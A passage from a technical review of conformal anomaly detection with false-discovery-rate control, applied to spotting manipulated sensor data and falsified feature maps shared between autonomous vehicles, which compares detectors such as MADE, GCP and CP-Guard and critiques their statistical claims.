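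The FDR bound also holds on average over calibration sets, so the FDR for a particular set can exceed it. Bates and colleagues repeatedly split several public data sets at random and ran BH with Storey's correction and a target FDR of 20%. On a collection of handwritten digits, the FDR averaged 20.2%, but it reached 26.6% or more for one split in ten. Calibration-conditional p-values lowered that 26.6% to 17.3%, but they also lowered the share of outliers found from 42% to 10%. On another data set, where the outliers were very easy to distinguish, 98% were found with or without the adjustment.

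### Where Fisher's test fails

An operator may first want to know whether a batch contains any anomalies. Fisher's test seems well suited to this because it can combine weak evidence from many inputs. If the m p-values are independent and uniform, its statistic has a mean of 2m and a standard deviation of 2√m. The test rejects the hypothesis of no anomalies when the statistic is too large for that distribution.

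The shared calibration set leaves the mean almost unchanged but widens the distribution. If the batch is γ times as large as the calibration set, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + γ). A cutoff that should lie z standard deviations above the mean then lies only z/√(1 + γ) above it. Bates and colleagues prove that, as both sets grow, the false alarm probability of a test at level α approaches

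1 − Φ(z / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is its 1 − α quantile, about 1.645 for a 5% test. With a batch three times the size of the calibration set, the square root is 2, so the cutoff is only 0.82 standard deviations above the mean. The true false alarm probability is then about 20.5%.

Some calibration sets can produce a much higher false alarm probability. In the same limit, the probability for a given calibration set behaves like 1 − Φ(z + √γ W), where W is a standard normal random variable that represents chance variation between calibration sets. The table shows the values of both formulas for a nominal 5% test.

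| Batch size divided by calibration size | Average false alarm probability | Level that one calibration set in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 99.2% |

The median calibration set gives exactly 5% in every row, so half of all operators would notice nothing wrong. The others would tend to keep finding anomalies in clean batches, because they use the same unlucky calibration set for every batch.

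The average error is simple to correct. Bates and colleagues divide the distance between Fisher's statistic, F, and its mean, 2m, by √(1 + γ). They then compare the adjusted statistic, 2m + (F − 2m)/√(1 + γ), with the usual cutoff. For 3,000 scans and 1,000 calibration scans, this halves the distance between F and 6,000. Dividing all of F by √(1 + γ) would be too cautious, because it would also shrink the mean.

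Small batches avoid most of the problem and can still add a lot of power. In other experiments, Bates and colleagues grouped inputs into batches of ten, applied Fisher's test to each batch and used BH to select batches. On the handwritten digits, this found 97% of the batches that contained outliers, at a target FDR of 10%. Testing the digits individually had found 42% of the outliers at the looser target of 20%. About half the digits in the affected batches were outliers, which favours a test that adds up evidence. In a similar simulation, the Simes test found no batches because no single p-value was small enough. An operator who expects attacks to last several scans could use such batches to find the affected part of a recording, and then inspect its scans by hand.

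### When a valid rule finds nothing

A rule that never flags anything has an FDR of zero, so proving that a rule controls the FDR doesn't show that it can detect anomalies. Hennhöfer and Preisach examine when BH with conformal p-values can find anomalies. They measure power as the average share of a batch's anomalies that the rule flags.

The first limit comes from the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). BH can flag k inputs only if

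1/(n + 1) ≤ kα/m.

With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and α = 0.10, the right-hand side is k/10,000, so k must be at least 10 and BH flags either no inputs or at least ten. If the batch contains ten anomalies that all score above the whole calibration set, BH finds all of them. If it contains five such anomalies, the power is 0.031. BH then finds them only when enough benign inputs also have very small p-values, which mostly occurs when the largest calibration score is unusually low. A better detector cannot raise this power, because the five anomalies already have the smallest possible p-values.

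Adding calibration data removes this limit abruptly. The power for five perfect anomalies rises from 0.333 with 1,998 calibration inputs to 1 with 1,999, because the required number of flags drops from six to five. Just before such a jump, extra data can slightly lower the power. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 calibration inputs lowers it from 0.031 to 0.024, because benign inputs become less likely to reach the smallest p-value.

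For the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) to flag anomalies without help from normal inputs that also have low p-values, n + 1 must be at least 1/(απ₁), where n is the number of calibration inputs, α is the target FDR and π₁ is the share of anomalies in the batch. If one scan in 10,000 is manipulated and the target FDR is 10%, the operator needs at least 99,999 calibration scans. A larger batch with the same share of anomalies doesn't change this requirement.

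The second limit comes from the scores. Suppose a cutoff flags a share t of benign inputs and a share G of anomalies. In a large batch, BH can use that cutoff only if

G/t ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1)/π₁.

If the target is 10% and 5% of inputs are anomalous, the right-hand side is 181, so the detector needs a cutoff that an anomaly is 181 times as likely as a benign input to exceed. If only one input in 10,000 is anomalous, the required ratio is about 90,000.

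A high AUROC does not ensure such a ratio, because AUROC mostly reflects performance at cutoffs far looser than the ones BH uses. Hennhöfer and Preisach applied BH to the two score models described earlier, both with an AUROC of 0.9, in batches of 1,000 inputs with 5% anomalies. With 1,000 calibration inputs, BH found 0.02% of the anomalies using the first score and 49.5% using the second. The ratio G/t for the first score is never above 9, so more calibration data would not have helped. The second score reaches the required 181 at a cutoff that flags about 0.3% of benign inputs and 52% of anomalies.

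Real detectors show the same pattern. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested three anomaly detectors on eight public data sets, in batches of 100 with five anomalies each and a target FDR of 10%. The table shows four of the data sets, each with the detector that had the highest AUROC on it.

| Data set | AUROC | Anomalies caught when 0.5% of benign inputs are flagged | Power, 100 calibration inputs | Power, 250 | Power, 2,000 |
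|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.998 | 98% | 0.8% | 72% | 96% |
| PageBlocks | 0.971 | 36% | 0.4% | 10% | 25% |
| Pendigits | 0.970 | 21% | 0.0% | 4% | 4% |
| Satellite | 0.867 | 42% | 0.0% | 10% | 34% |

The rank limit prevents every detector from finding anomalies with 100 calibration inputs, but it no longer applies with 250, and the results then depend on the scores. The detector for Satellite has by far the lowest AUROC of the four but finds eight times as many anomalies as the one for Pendigits. Across all 24 pairs of detector and data set, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the AUROC and 0.92 with the share of anomalies caught at the 0.5% cutoff. An operator who wants to use BH should therefore compare detectors by that share, although measuring it requires labelled anomalies, and future attacks may not resemble them.

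### Learning the score from the batch

Most detectors are trained only on benign data, so they rely on assumptions about how an attack would differ from it. The batch being tested may contain this information. AdaDetect, a method by Marandon and colleagues, extracts it without labels showing which inputs are anomalous.

The operator splits the benign inputs into a training set and a calibration set, then mixes the calibration set with the unlabelled batch. A classifier learns to distinguish the training set from the mixture, and the score is its estimate of the probability that an input belongs to the mixture. Because benign inputs occur in both the training set and the mixture, the classifier can separate them only by chance. Anomalies occur only in the mixture, so the classifier learns to give high scores to inputs with the features they share. The operator then computes conformal p-values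 from the scores and applies BH as usual.

This method trains the classifier on the calibration inputs, which would normally make the p-values invalid. It is safe here because the training data don't identify which inputs in the mixture come from the calibration set and which from the batch. Any overfitting affects both sets alike, so their scores remain exchangeable. Marandon and colleagues prove that the p-values are still PRDS and that the FDR bound holds even if the classifier is poor.

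In tests with 5,000 benign inputs and batches of 1,000 inputs, 10% of them anomalies, AdaDetect often found many more anomalies than detectors trained only on benign data. At a target FDR of 10%, AdaDetect with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, found 85% of fraudulent credit card transactions, while a forest-based detector trained only on benign data found 39%. In a test on handwritten digits, with fours as benign data and nines as anomalies, an image network found 93% of the nines when trained with AdaDetect and 3% when trained only on fours. AdaDetect with a random forest also found only 3% of the nines, so the method depends on a suitable classifier.

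AdaDetect's classifier needs enough similar anomalies to learn from, so the method is less promising for a single manipulated scan in a long recording. AdaDetect also has to retrain the classifier for each new batch, which is easier in a data centre than in a moving car.

### Conformal e-values

Because the benign data are split at random, two analysts with the same recordings can also flag different scans. Repeating the analysis with many splits and averaging the p-values would require a correction, such as doubling the average, which reduces power. E-values are another measure of evidence, and they can be averaged without a correction. An e-value is a random number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis.

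The version of BH for e-values, called e-BH, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the inputs with the k largest e-values. If it flags R inputs, each has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/m times that e-value. The false share of the flags is the sum of 1/R over the flagged benign inputs, so it is at most α/m times the sum of all benign e-values. That sum has an expected value of at most m, so the FDR, which is the expected false share, is at most α however the e-values depend on one another.

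*Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) uses this to combine several splits. In each split, an input gets an e-value of zero if its score is below a BH-type threshold. Otherwise, its e-value is n + 1 divided by one plus the number of calibration scores that reach the threshold. In the example with 999 calibration scans, three of which reach the threshold, each of the 40 flagged scans gets an e-value of 1000/4 = 250. With m = 500 and α = 0.05, e-BH requires e-values of at least m/(40α) = 250 to flag 40 scans, so with a single split it flags the same 40 as BH. With several splits, the method averages each input's e-values and applies e-BH to the averages.

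In simulations, averaging over ten splits made the flagged set more stable. It also found more anomalies than a single run of AdaDetect when the anomalies were easy to distinguish, but fewer when they were faint. A faint anomaly may pass the threshold in only a few splits, and the zeros it gets in the others lower its average.

*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids splitting the benign data, so every benign input serves for both training and calibration. One version trains a single model on the benign data and the batch together, without labels to distinguish them, and ordinary BH remains valid for the resulting p-values. Another trains a separate model for each input in the batch and can choose the best model type for each. Those p-values need not be PRDS, and Lee and colleagues construct a case in which BH exceeds its FDR limit, though the e-values keep their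 guarantee. The method is most useful when benign data are scarce, but the second version may require training many models.

Logged data also include times and places, and attacks may cluster in both. For example, a laser at one junction would affect only scans taken near it. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a method that gives more weight to inputs from places or periods where anomalies seem common. To keep the comparison fair, the method pairs every input in the batch with an extra benign input and gives both the same weight. It then estimates the number of false flags by counting the benign inputs that look more anomalous than the inputs they are paired with. This controls the FDR but requires as many extra benign inputs as the batch contains. The method also adds one to its estimate of false flags,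 so with a 10% target it flags either at least ten inputs or none.

### Reviewing logs and deciding about one frame

The FDR is a natural measure when every flag takes about the same amount of work to review. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank whose staff review suspicious transactions and may have to contact the customer. The same applies to a fleet operator who sends flagged scans to an engineer. The operator has the whole log before the review begins and can wait an hour for the result without harm.

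A car that has to decide whether to trust the current frame has a batch of one. BH then flags the frame if its p-value is at most α, as in an ordinary test that limits the probability of a false alarm. If recent frames were added to the batch, the decision about the current frame would also depend on their p-values. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated this effect by keeping one anomaly and its p-value fixed while changing the rest of the batch. With a detector whose AUROC was 0.99, BH flagged the anomaly 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% in a batch of 250. When nine of the other inputs in the larger batch were also anomalous, the rate rose to 69.9%.

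Obvious fakes also cause more clean frames to be flagged. If 300 of 1,000 frames are obvious fakes, BH with a 10% target raises its cutoff to about 0.032 and flags about 23 of the 700 clean frames. An engineer reviewing the log would hardly mind 23 clean frames among 323. But a car that rejects flagged frames would discard 3.2% of its clean data during an attack, and someone who can insert fake frames could raise the cutoff on purpose.

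When there is no attack, the FDR equals the chance of flagging anything in the batch. An operator who runs BH once a day with a 10% target could therefore have about one false alert every ten clean days. A car that applied the same rule to successive batches of 250 frames, at ten frames a second, could have one about every four minutes.

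## Detecting falsified messages between vehicles

In every frame, a vehicle receives a small batch of messages from its neighbours and has a fraction of a second to decide which to use. MADE and GCP, two detectors built for this task, compute conformal p-values and apply the BH rule to them. MADE applies the rule to two scores for the same sender, while GCP computes one score per sender and applies the rule across all senders in range.

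### Shared feature maps and a malicious sender

In many research systems, vehicles share feature maps rather than raw point clouds, which need a lot of bandwidth, or lists of detected objects, which are compact but leave out most of what the sensor recorded. A neural network in each vehicle, the encoder, turns a lidar scan into a feature map, a grid of numbers laid out like a map of the road. The receiving vehicle, called the ego vehicle, fuses the maps it receives with its own, and another network, the decoder, turns the fused map into boxes around cars and other objects.

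An attacker who controls one participating vehicle can alter its feature map before sending it. Zhang and colleagues point out that network security standards don't prevent this, because the attacker changes the data before the software puts them in a protected message. The attacker also has copies of the neural networks, since every participant needs them, and can use them to search for a small change that does a lot of damage.

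*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) defends against such an attack. The attacker repeatedly adjusts a genuine map to make the ego vehicle's boxes less confident and less accurate, while keeping each number within a fixed distance of its original value. This search requires the other vehicles' data for the current frame, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic because those data may not arrive in time. Their own attack, which prepares the change one frame ahead and makes a chosen object appear or disappear, succeeded more than 86% of the time in simulation. Such a targeted attack may also disturb far fewer boxes than the attack in MADE's tests, which damages as many as it can.

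### MADE's two scores

MADE assumes that the ego vehicle is honest and has a collection of benign feature maps. The ego vehicle inspects one sender at a time. It runs the decoder on its own map, then on that map fused with the sender's, and compares the results.

The match loss compares the boxes. MADE pairs each box from the ego vehicle's own map with a box of the same class from the fused map, choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is

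max(p − p′, 0) + φ × (1 − IoU).

Here p is the confidence in the object before fusion, p′ is the confidence afterwards, and IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The constant φ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1, weights changes in position against changes in confidence. MADE averages the costs within each class and adds up the averages.

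For example, suppose the ego vehicle detects two cars by itself, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. After fusion with an honest sender's map, the confidences are 0.85 and 0.9, and the boxes have IoUs of 0.9 and 0.95 with the original ones. The costs are 0.15 and 0.05, so the match loss is 0.10. If a malicious sender's map lowers the second confidence to 0.2 and the second IoU to 0.3, that car's cost rises to 1.3 and the match loss to about 0.73.

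A rise in confidence adds nothing to the match loss, and boxes that appear only after fusion hardly affect it. This is deliberate, because collaboration is supposed to reveal objects that the ego vehicle missed. But as a result, a fake car in a place the ego vehicle cannot see may leave the loss almost unchanged.

To compute the reconstruction loss, MADE subtracts the ego vehicle's map before fusion from the map after fusion, which leaves the change the sender caused. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, learns to reproduce such changes by training on benign pairs of maps. It should restore an unfamiliar change less accurately, so MADE uses the size of its error as the score.

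MADE ranks each of its two losses against that loss's own calibration set to get two conformal p-values. It flags the sender if the smaller p-value is at most α/2 or the larger is at most α. At α = 0.05, one p-value of 0.025 is enough, and so are two of 0.05. This rule is the Simes test for two p-values, so when both are valid, the false alarm probability is at most 5% if they are independent and at most 7.5% however they depend on each other. The ego vehicle leaves a flagged sender's map out of the fusion.

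### Results in simulation and on real roads

Zhao and colleagues tested MADE on two data sets. V2X-Sim is a simulation in which several vehicles or roadside units observe the same traffic. The researchers took the defender's data from eight scenes with two or three participants, including 2,800 calibration pairs for the match loss, and tested on three scenes with four participants. In the test scenes, each participant took a turn as the ego vehicle, and one of the others was chosen at random as the attacker. DAIR-V2X contains recordings from real roads, with one vehicle and one roadside unit in each scene. The roadside unit was the attacker, and the calibration set had 1,000 pairs.

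The next table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a system finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. The oracle is given the attacker's identity and drops only that sender. ROBOSAC, an earlier defence, fuses messages from random groups of senders to look for a group whose results match the ego vehicle's own.

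| Defence | V2X-Sim, no attack | V2X-Sim, weakest attack | V2X-Sim, strongest attack | DAIR-V2X, no attack | DAIR-V2X, weakest attack | DAIR-V2X, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 53.30 | 22.40 | 64.97 | 47.40 | 27.99 |
| Oracle | 61.82 | 59.76 | 59.76 | 64.97 | 59.43 | 59.43 |
| ROBOSAC | 59.54 | 54.13 | 53.97 | 64.97 | 47.75 | 42.84 |
| Match loss alone | 61.91 | 56.56 | 57.79 | 64.87 | 57.11 | 58.95 |
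| Reconstruction loss alone | 60.38 | 54.77 | 50.35 | 60.16 | 57.99 | 58.04 |
| MADE | 61.10 | 56.91 | 58.40 | 60.58 | 58.45 | 59.28 |

MADE comes close to the oracle under strong attacks and clearly beats ROBOSAC. Most of its performance comes from the match loss, which on its own is never more than 1.4 points behind MADE under attack. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that uses no past data for calibration and instead looks for outliers among the current frame's match losses. It reached only 45.89 with one attacker on V2X-Sim, so the calibration data improve the results substantially.

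### More false alarms than the nominal level

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often each detector flagged honest and malicious senders on V2X-Sim at a nominal level of 5%. The false alarm rates below are the lowest and highest across three attack strengths.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Weakest attack caught | Medium attack caught | Strongest attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match loss alone | 12.4–15.0% | 66.7% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
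| Reconstruction loss alone | 1.5–2.5% | 25.5% | 73.3% | 82.5% |
| MADE | 5.5–7.6% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 94.7% |

Zhao and colleagues describe MADE's false alarm rate as controlled and close to 5%, but the match loss alone flagged honest senders two and a half to three times as often as it should. Dependence between tests cannot explain this, because a detector with one score performs only one test. MADE's rate is lower largely because it requires a p-value of at most 0.025 when only one score is abnormal, and because the reconstruction loss was rarely abnormal for honest senders. Zhao and colleagues do not report a test of the match loss alone at a nominal 2.5%, which would have shown how much the reconstruction loss adds.

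An unlucky calibration set is also an unlikely explanation if the 2,800 calibration pairs were independent. The false alarm probability would then follow a Beta(140, 2661) distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, and even 12.4% would be 18 standard deviations above the mean.

A more likely cause is that the calibration and test data came from different scenes. MADE always fuses two maps at a time, so the number of participants should not matter in itself. But different roads, traffic and distances between vehicles can change how much an honest sender shifts the ego vehicle's boxes. Zhao and colleagues separated the scenes to test the detector under unfamiliar conditions. This makes the experiment more realistic, but it removes the exchangeability that the 5% limit depends on.

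The calibration pairs were probably not independent either. Zhao and colleagues define the defender's pairs as all ordered pairs of benign maps, so each map can appear in many pairs, and 54 maps would be enough to form 2,800. If the pairs contained only about as much information as 54 independent ones, the standard deviation would be roughly 3 percentage points, and a rate of 12.4% would be unlikely but could plausibly occur by chance.

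All ordered pairs of maps would include some from different moments or places, whereas real collaborators see the same road at the same time. Fusing unrelated maps should cause unusually large changes, which would make the calibration scores too high and false alarms too rare. This might explain the low false alarm rate for the reconstruction loss.

The variation across attack strengths is another sign of noise. An honest sender's map does not depend on how strongly someone else attacks, and MADE inspects each sender separately. The false alarm rate should therefore be the same in all three experiments, apart from the random choice of attacker. For the match loss, it ranged from 12.4% to 15.0%, which suggests that the test itself is accurate only to a few percentage points.

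### The cost in clean traffic

A false alarm here is less serious than an unnecessary emergency stop, because the ego vehicle only ignores one map in one frame. But if it ignores too many maps, it loses the benefit of collaborating. We can measure this loss by comparing average precision in clean traffic with the average precision of the ego vehicle alone.

In DAIR-V2X, the vehicle receives data from only one sender. The oracle drops that sender under attack, so its score of 59.43 is the vehicle's precision without sharing. Sharing raises precision to 64.97, a gain of 5.54 points. With MADE running and nobody attacking, precision is 60.58, so about four fifths of that gain is lost. For V2X-Sim, Zhao and colleagues also ran a test in which all three other participants attacked. The oracle dropped all three and scored 49.56, which is the precision without sharing on that dataset. The table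 applies the same calculation to each detector.

| Detector | Benefit lost in clean traffic, V2X-Sim | Benefit lost in clean traffic, DAIR-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 19% | 0% |
| Match loss alone | None | 2% |
| Reconstruction loss alone | 12% | 87% |
| MADE | 6% | 79% |

MADE's 6% performance drop on V2X-Sim is consistent with its false alarm rate of 5.5–7.6%. On DAIR-V2X, a detector that wrongly dropped the sender in 5% of frames should lose about 0.3 points, but MADE lost 4.4. Zhao and colleagues report no false alarm rate for DAIR-V2X, but it must have been far above 5%, and nearly all the excess false alarms came from the reconstruction loss.

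That score may be especially likely to reject useful senders. On V2X-Sim, it flagged only about 2% of honest senders but lost 12% of the benefit, while the match loss flagged at least 12% of honest senders and lost none of it. A sender with a very different view adds the most information but also changes the fused map the most, so a roadside unit, whose view differs greatly from a car's, could look suspicious.

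Zhao and colleagues used 4,800 DAIR-V2X frames to train the object detector and kept about 1,800 for MADE and its evaluation. With two participants, 1,800 frames can supply at most 3,600 ordered pairs of simultaneous maps, but the autoencoder's training set had 3,811 examples. Some pairs must therefore have mixed different frames or come from the frames that trained the object detector. If the calibration pairs were drawn the same way, they could differ systematically from pairs in new traffic.

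A vehicle that simply ignored the roadside unit would score 59.43 whether or not anyone attacked. MADE is 1.15 points better than that in clean traffic and 0.15 to 0.98 points worse under attack, so it hardly improves on not collaborating at all. The match loss alone is the better choice on this data set unless attacks are very common. Even against the weakest attack, where the reconstruction loss helps most, adding it pays off in average precision only if the attacker is active in more than about three quarters of frames. (This treats a point of precision as equally valuable in both situations. A designer who worries more about collisions than about blind spots may weigh them differently.)

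### GCP's single score per sender

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GCP*, try to reduce the penalty for honest senders that see more than the ego vehicle. Their spatial score uses the same kind of cost as the match loss, but multiplies each box's cost by the ego vehicle's confidence in that part of the map. Disagreement about a car directly ahead then counts much more than disagreement about something half hidden behind a truck.

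The temporal score covers the regions where the ego vehicle's detections have low confidence. GCP traces each low-confidence box back through the previous five frames and passes its path to an autoencoder trained on normal movement. A path that jumps around is hard to reconstruct, which raises the score. If GCP cannot trace a box back, it adds a fixed penalty.

GCP adds the two scores with learned weights and ranks the sum against a calibration set, which gives one p-value per sender. As with any merged score, dependence between the two parts does not invalidate the p-value, provided that nobody tuned the weights on the calibration data. When a vehicle has just come into range, only the spatial score is available until GCP has enough past frames from it, and that score would need its own calibration set.

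GCP then applies the BH rule to the p-values of all senders in a frame to limit the FDR, here the expected share of honest senders among those flagged. MADE is instead designed to limit the chance of flagging any given honest sender.

Tao and colleagues tested GCP on V2X-Sim with two attackers who sent falsified maps only some of the time. The table shows average precision for three standard methods of optimizing the attack.

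| Defence | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.65 | 17.70 | 38.27 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.31 | 73.90 | 73.48 |
| CP-Guard | 76.54 | 75.82 | 76.12 |
| MADE | 77.07 | 76.28 | 76.61 |
| GCP | 77.54 | 76.81 | 77.40 |

GCP scores 0.47 to 0.79 points higher than MADE. Its abstract lists improvements of 5–8% under such attacks, but a simple voting scheme was the only defence tested that trailed GCP by that much. Against projected gradient descent, the spatial score alone reached 77.21, and adding the temporal score raised this by only 0.33 points. The temporal score matters much more against an attack that Tao and colleagues designed to hide changes in the ego vehicle's blind areas.

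GCP took about 26 milliseconds per frame on a graphics card, well within the 100 milliseconds between scans of a lidar running at ten frames a second. MADE was somewhat faster.

### An operating level of 0.36

Tao and colleagues set α to 0.36 for GCP. When every sender is honest, the FDR equals the chance of at least one false flag. With valid and independent p-values, GCP would then flag at least one honest sender in 36% of frames, or 3.6 times a second at ten frames a second.

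With five senders, BH at this level flags a given honest sender about 13% of the time, and with four about 15%, so it would not drop 36% of honest maps. Precision in clean traffic fell from 80.52 to 78.42 with GCP running, while the ego vehicle alone scored 64.08. GCP therefore lost 13% of the precision gained by sharing, about what these flagging rates would suggest.

Honest senders are more likely to be excluded when attackers are present, because obvious fakes raise the BH cutoff for the other senders. If two of five senders have extremely small p-values, the cutoff for a third is 3/5 of the BH level of 0.36, or 0.216, so an honest sender has at least a 21.6% chance of being excluded.

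The choice of level also rests on little data. Tao and colleagues examined 389 samples from a single scene and report that GCP detected every attack in them at a level of 0.36. A level chosen to detect every known attack is a tuned threshold. It may work well, but its detection rate on the same samples is not evidence of how well it will work on others.

### Two claims about dependence

The plain BH rule, which GCP uses, does not guarantee an FDR below α under arbitrary dependence between the tests, although Tao and colleagues state that it does. The general limit is α times the harmonic sum. For five senders that sum is 2.28, so running BH at a level of 0.36 guarantees only an FDR of at most 82%. To guarantee 36% under any dependence, GCP would have to run BH at a level of about 0.16.

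They also argue that the PRDS condition holds because the correlations between senders' scores were all positive, from 0.02 to 0.51. But positive correlations are not enough to establish PRDS, which restricts the whole joint distribution.

The earlier worst case for the Simes test, in which two p-values are often moderately small together but never very small together, is also a counterexample here. Suppose the p-values of two honest senders follow that pattern at α = 0.36 and are equal whenever both exceed 0.36. Each is still uniform between 0 and 1, and their correlation is about 0.16, well inside the range that Tao and colleagues observed, but the FDR is 54% instead of 36%.

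Real senders are unlikely to behave this way, and positive dependence is plausible. For example, if dirt covers part of the ego vehicle's lidar, every sender will seem to disagree with it. But the PRDS theorem by Bates and colleagues assumes that the benign inputs are independent, whereas senders in one frame observe the same road and GCP compares all of them with the same ego vehicle. Dirt on the lidar would also make the frame unlike the calibration data, so the individual p-values would no longer be valid, even if PRDS held.

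An engineer could avoid making assumptions about how the senders' p-values depend on each other by using the Bonferroni rule, which tests each sender at a fixed level and is valid under any dependence. With five senders, the rule keeps the chance of any false alarm in a frame to at most 5% by flagging a sender only when its p-value is 0.01 or less.

### Detectors without conformal p-values

Most competing defences also look for disagreement with the ego vehicle, but set the threshold differently. *CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) splits the senders into two groups, fuses each group's maps with the ego vehicle's and compares the result with what the ego vehicle sees alone. If a group agrees well enough, the ego vehicle accepts every sender in it. Otherwise it splits the group again. Unlike ROBOSAC, this search doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers.

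Splitting the group reduces the number of checks only when the group is large. In tests with five vehicles, CP-Guard needed 6.7 checks on average and ROBOSAC 7.1, whereas MADE needs four because it checks each sender once.

Hu and colleagues tuned CP-Guard's threshold by hand, and the system's accuracy under attack depends on the value chosen. They measured how well the system labelled each part of a map of the road. The ego vehicle alone scored 37.09, and collaboration without an attacker scored 40.45. Under attack, a threshold of 0.08 gave 39.34. A lax threshold of 0.02 let the attacker through and gave 25.97, while a strict one of 0.15 gave 37.52 because the ego vehicle rejected many honest senders and worked almost alone. Hu and colleagues chose 0.08 using the attack they wanted to stop. A conformal threshold needs only benign data, which is an advantage when the next attack is unknown.

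*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adjusts its threshold during driving. It keeps recent agreement scores in two lists, one for accepted groups and one for rejected groups, and places the threshold midway between a high quantile of the first list and a low quantile of the second. Hu, Tao and colleagues state a theorem that, for an α of 5%, the system accepts at least 95% of honest groups, but their proof does not support this because it uses α where the calculation gives 1 − α. The threshold can lie just below the 95th percentile of honest scores, and since the system accepts only scores above the threshold, it could then reject almost 95% of honest groups.

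CP-uniGuard did well in simulation, with an average precision of 80.4 under projected gradient descent, compared with 81.8 without an attack. On DAIR-V2X, however, the vehicle might have done better by ignoring all messages. Hu and colleagues report a score of 58.31 for CP-uniGuard and an upper bound of 59.43, which they describe as performance without an attack. But Zhao and colleagues report 59.43 as the score for dropping the roadside unit, and 64.97 as the score without an attack. This comparison assumes that the two papers used the same setup, as several other identical figures suggest.

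A detector can also learn from examples of attacks. In *CP-Guard+*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on the differences between the ego vehicle's map and the sender's, using five known kinds of attack. On their own benchmark, it flagged about 0.1% of honest maps and caught 97% of attacks of moderate strength. Against weaker attacks it caught 82% overall, but only 56% of maps altered with random noise. They built the benchmark from 9,000 randomly chosen frames of V2X-Sim, so very similar frames probably ended up in both the training and the test data unless they kept all frames from a scene on the same side of the split.

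On V2X-Sim with one attacker, CP-Guard+ achieved an average precision of 71.88 at moderate attack strength, compared with 65.33 for MADE. When the attacks were twice as strong, CP-Guard+ led by only 65.66 to 65.02, and MADE was ahead on the Carlini-Wagner attack. An engineer could combine the two approaches by using the CP-Guard+ classifier's output as a detection score and ranking it against fresh benign messages. This would put a limit on false alarms while keeping what the classifier learned about attacks.

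All of these detectors assume that the ego vehicle's own sensors can be trusted. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop that assumption because an attacker could spoof the ego vehicle's lidar. They compare the current detections with those accepted in the previous frame. In their data, the overlap between consecutive frames was about 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely above 0.3 during an attack.

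When the overlap drops, the system divides all vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups and checks each group against the previous frame. It counts how often each vehicle was in a group that passed, then uses these counts to estimate the number of attackers and, with Bayes' rule, the probability that each vehicle is honest. With five vehicles, the system averaged 2.5 checks per frame and identified every attacker within about four frames. In one setting with two attackers, it misclassified 6% of honest vehicles. Identification takes much longer with more vehicles: about 100 frames for 15 vehicles (10 seconds at ten frames a second) and up to 500 frames for 20 (50 seconds).

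The method assumes that the first frame is clean and that a group containing an attacker never passes the check. An attacker who behaves honestly in some frames, as attackers do in GCP's tests, could pass and gain a reputation for honesty. Yu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the number of attackers converges under their assumptions, but they do not bound the false alarm probability. With two attackers, the system raised average precision from 17 or less without a defence to between 68.8 and 71.9. Collaboration without attackers scored 80.7 and a single vehicle scored 56.4, so the system kept about half the benefit of sharing even without a trusted vehicle.

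## Repeated alarms on a vehicle's own sensor stream

A detector that monitors a vehicle's own camera or lidar must test every frame for as long as the vehicle drives. At ten frames a second, a false alarm probability of 5% means 1,800 expected false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one an hour requires an alarm level of 1/36,000. With a single score, that level requires the 35,999 calibration frames calculated earlier.

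Some methods still test each observation at a conventional level. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, proposes a chart for factories that signals a problem whenever a conformal p-value falls below 0.05 or 0.01. That may suit a process that workers measure once an hour, but with a vehicle's camera, even the 0.01 limit would produce hundreds of false alarms an hour.

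Dependence between frames doesn't change these expected counts, but it makes the alarms come in bursts. An odd but harmless scene that lasts five seconds can set off 50 alarms in a row, so the 1,800 false alarms might come from only 36 scenes.

### Neighbouring frames as near copies

A car driving at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres between frames, so each frame shows almost the same street as the one before and gets almost the same score. One hour of recording supplies the 35,999 calibration frames, but they contain far less information than 35,999 independent frames would.

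Suppose the score stays constant for five seconds and then jumps to a new, independent value. An hour of recording then contains only 720 different scores. With the alarm level at 1/36,000, the detector flags a frame only if its score exceeds every score in the recording. A clean frame from a new scene does so with probability 1/721, which gives about 50 false alarms an hour instead of one. The engineer would need about 50 hours of recording to reach the intended rate. Real driving is probably worse than this model, since the weather, the type of road and the dirt on the lens can stay the same for a whole drive.

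### Combining p-values over a window

The detector can wait for several frames and combine their p-values. Bonferroni's rule, the doubled mean and the largest p-value in the window all remain valid however the frames depend on one another. The largest p-value is small only if every frame looks suspicious. Using it would cut the false alarm probability from α to α^K if the K frames were independent, but would leave it at α if they were identical.

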